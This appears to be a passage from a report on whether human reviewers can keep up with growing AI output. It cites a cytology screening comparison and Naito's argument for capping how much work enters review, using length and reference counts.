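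The benefit of machine-assisted screening also depends on how fast people work without the machines. *Assessment of manual workload limits in gynecologic cytology* compared results from three large trials. Machine-assisted screening was less sensitive for some abnormalities than screening by people who worked without the machines, examined no more than 50 slides a day and spent at least six minutes on each. Some of the machines' apparent advantage may therefore have come from comparing them with people who were rushed.

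### Limiting the amount of work

Each of these methods raises throughput once, while AI output may keep growing. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, argues that the number of items multiplied by the review time each needs must not exceed the reviewers' available hours. Otherwise, some items get no review or all of them get a less thorough one. If the load grows by 30 per cent a year, doubling capacity delays the shortage by only 2.6 years.

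Naito proposes capping how much work enters review, based on countable features such as length and number of references. He has not tested the cap, and in a patent office it would make some good applications wait. A company that generates its own drafts has an easier choice, because it can produce fewer of them.
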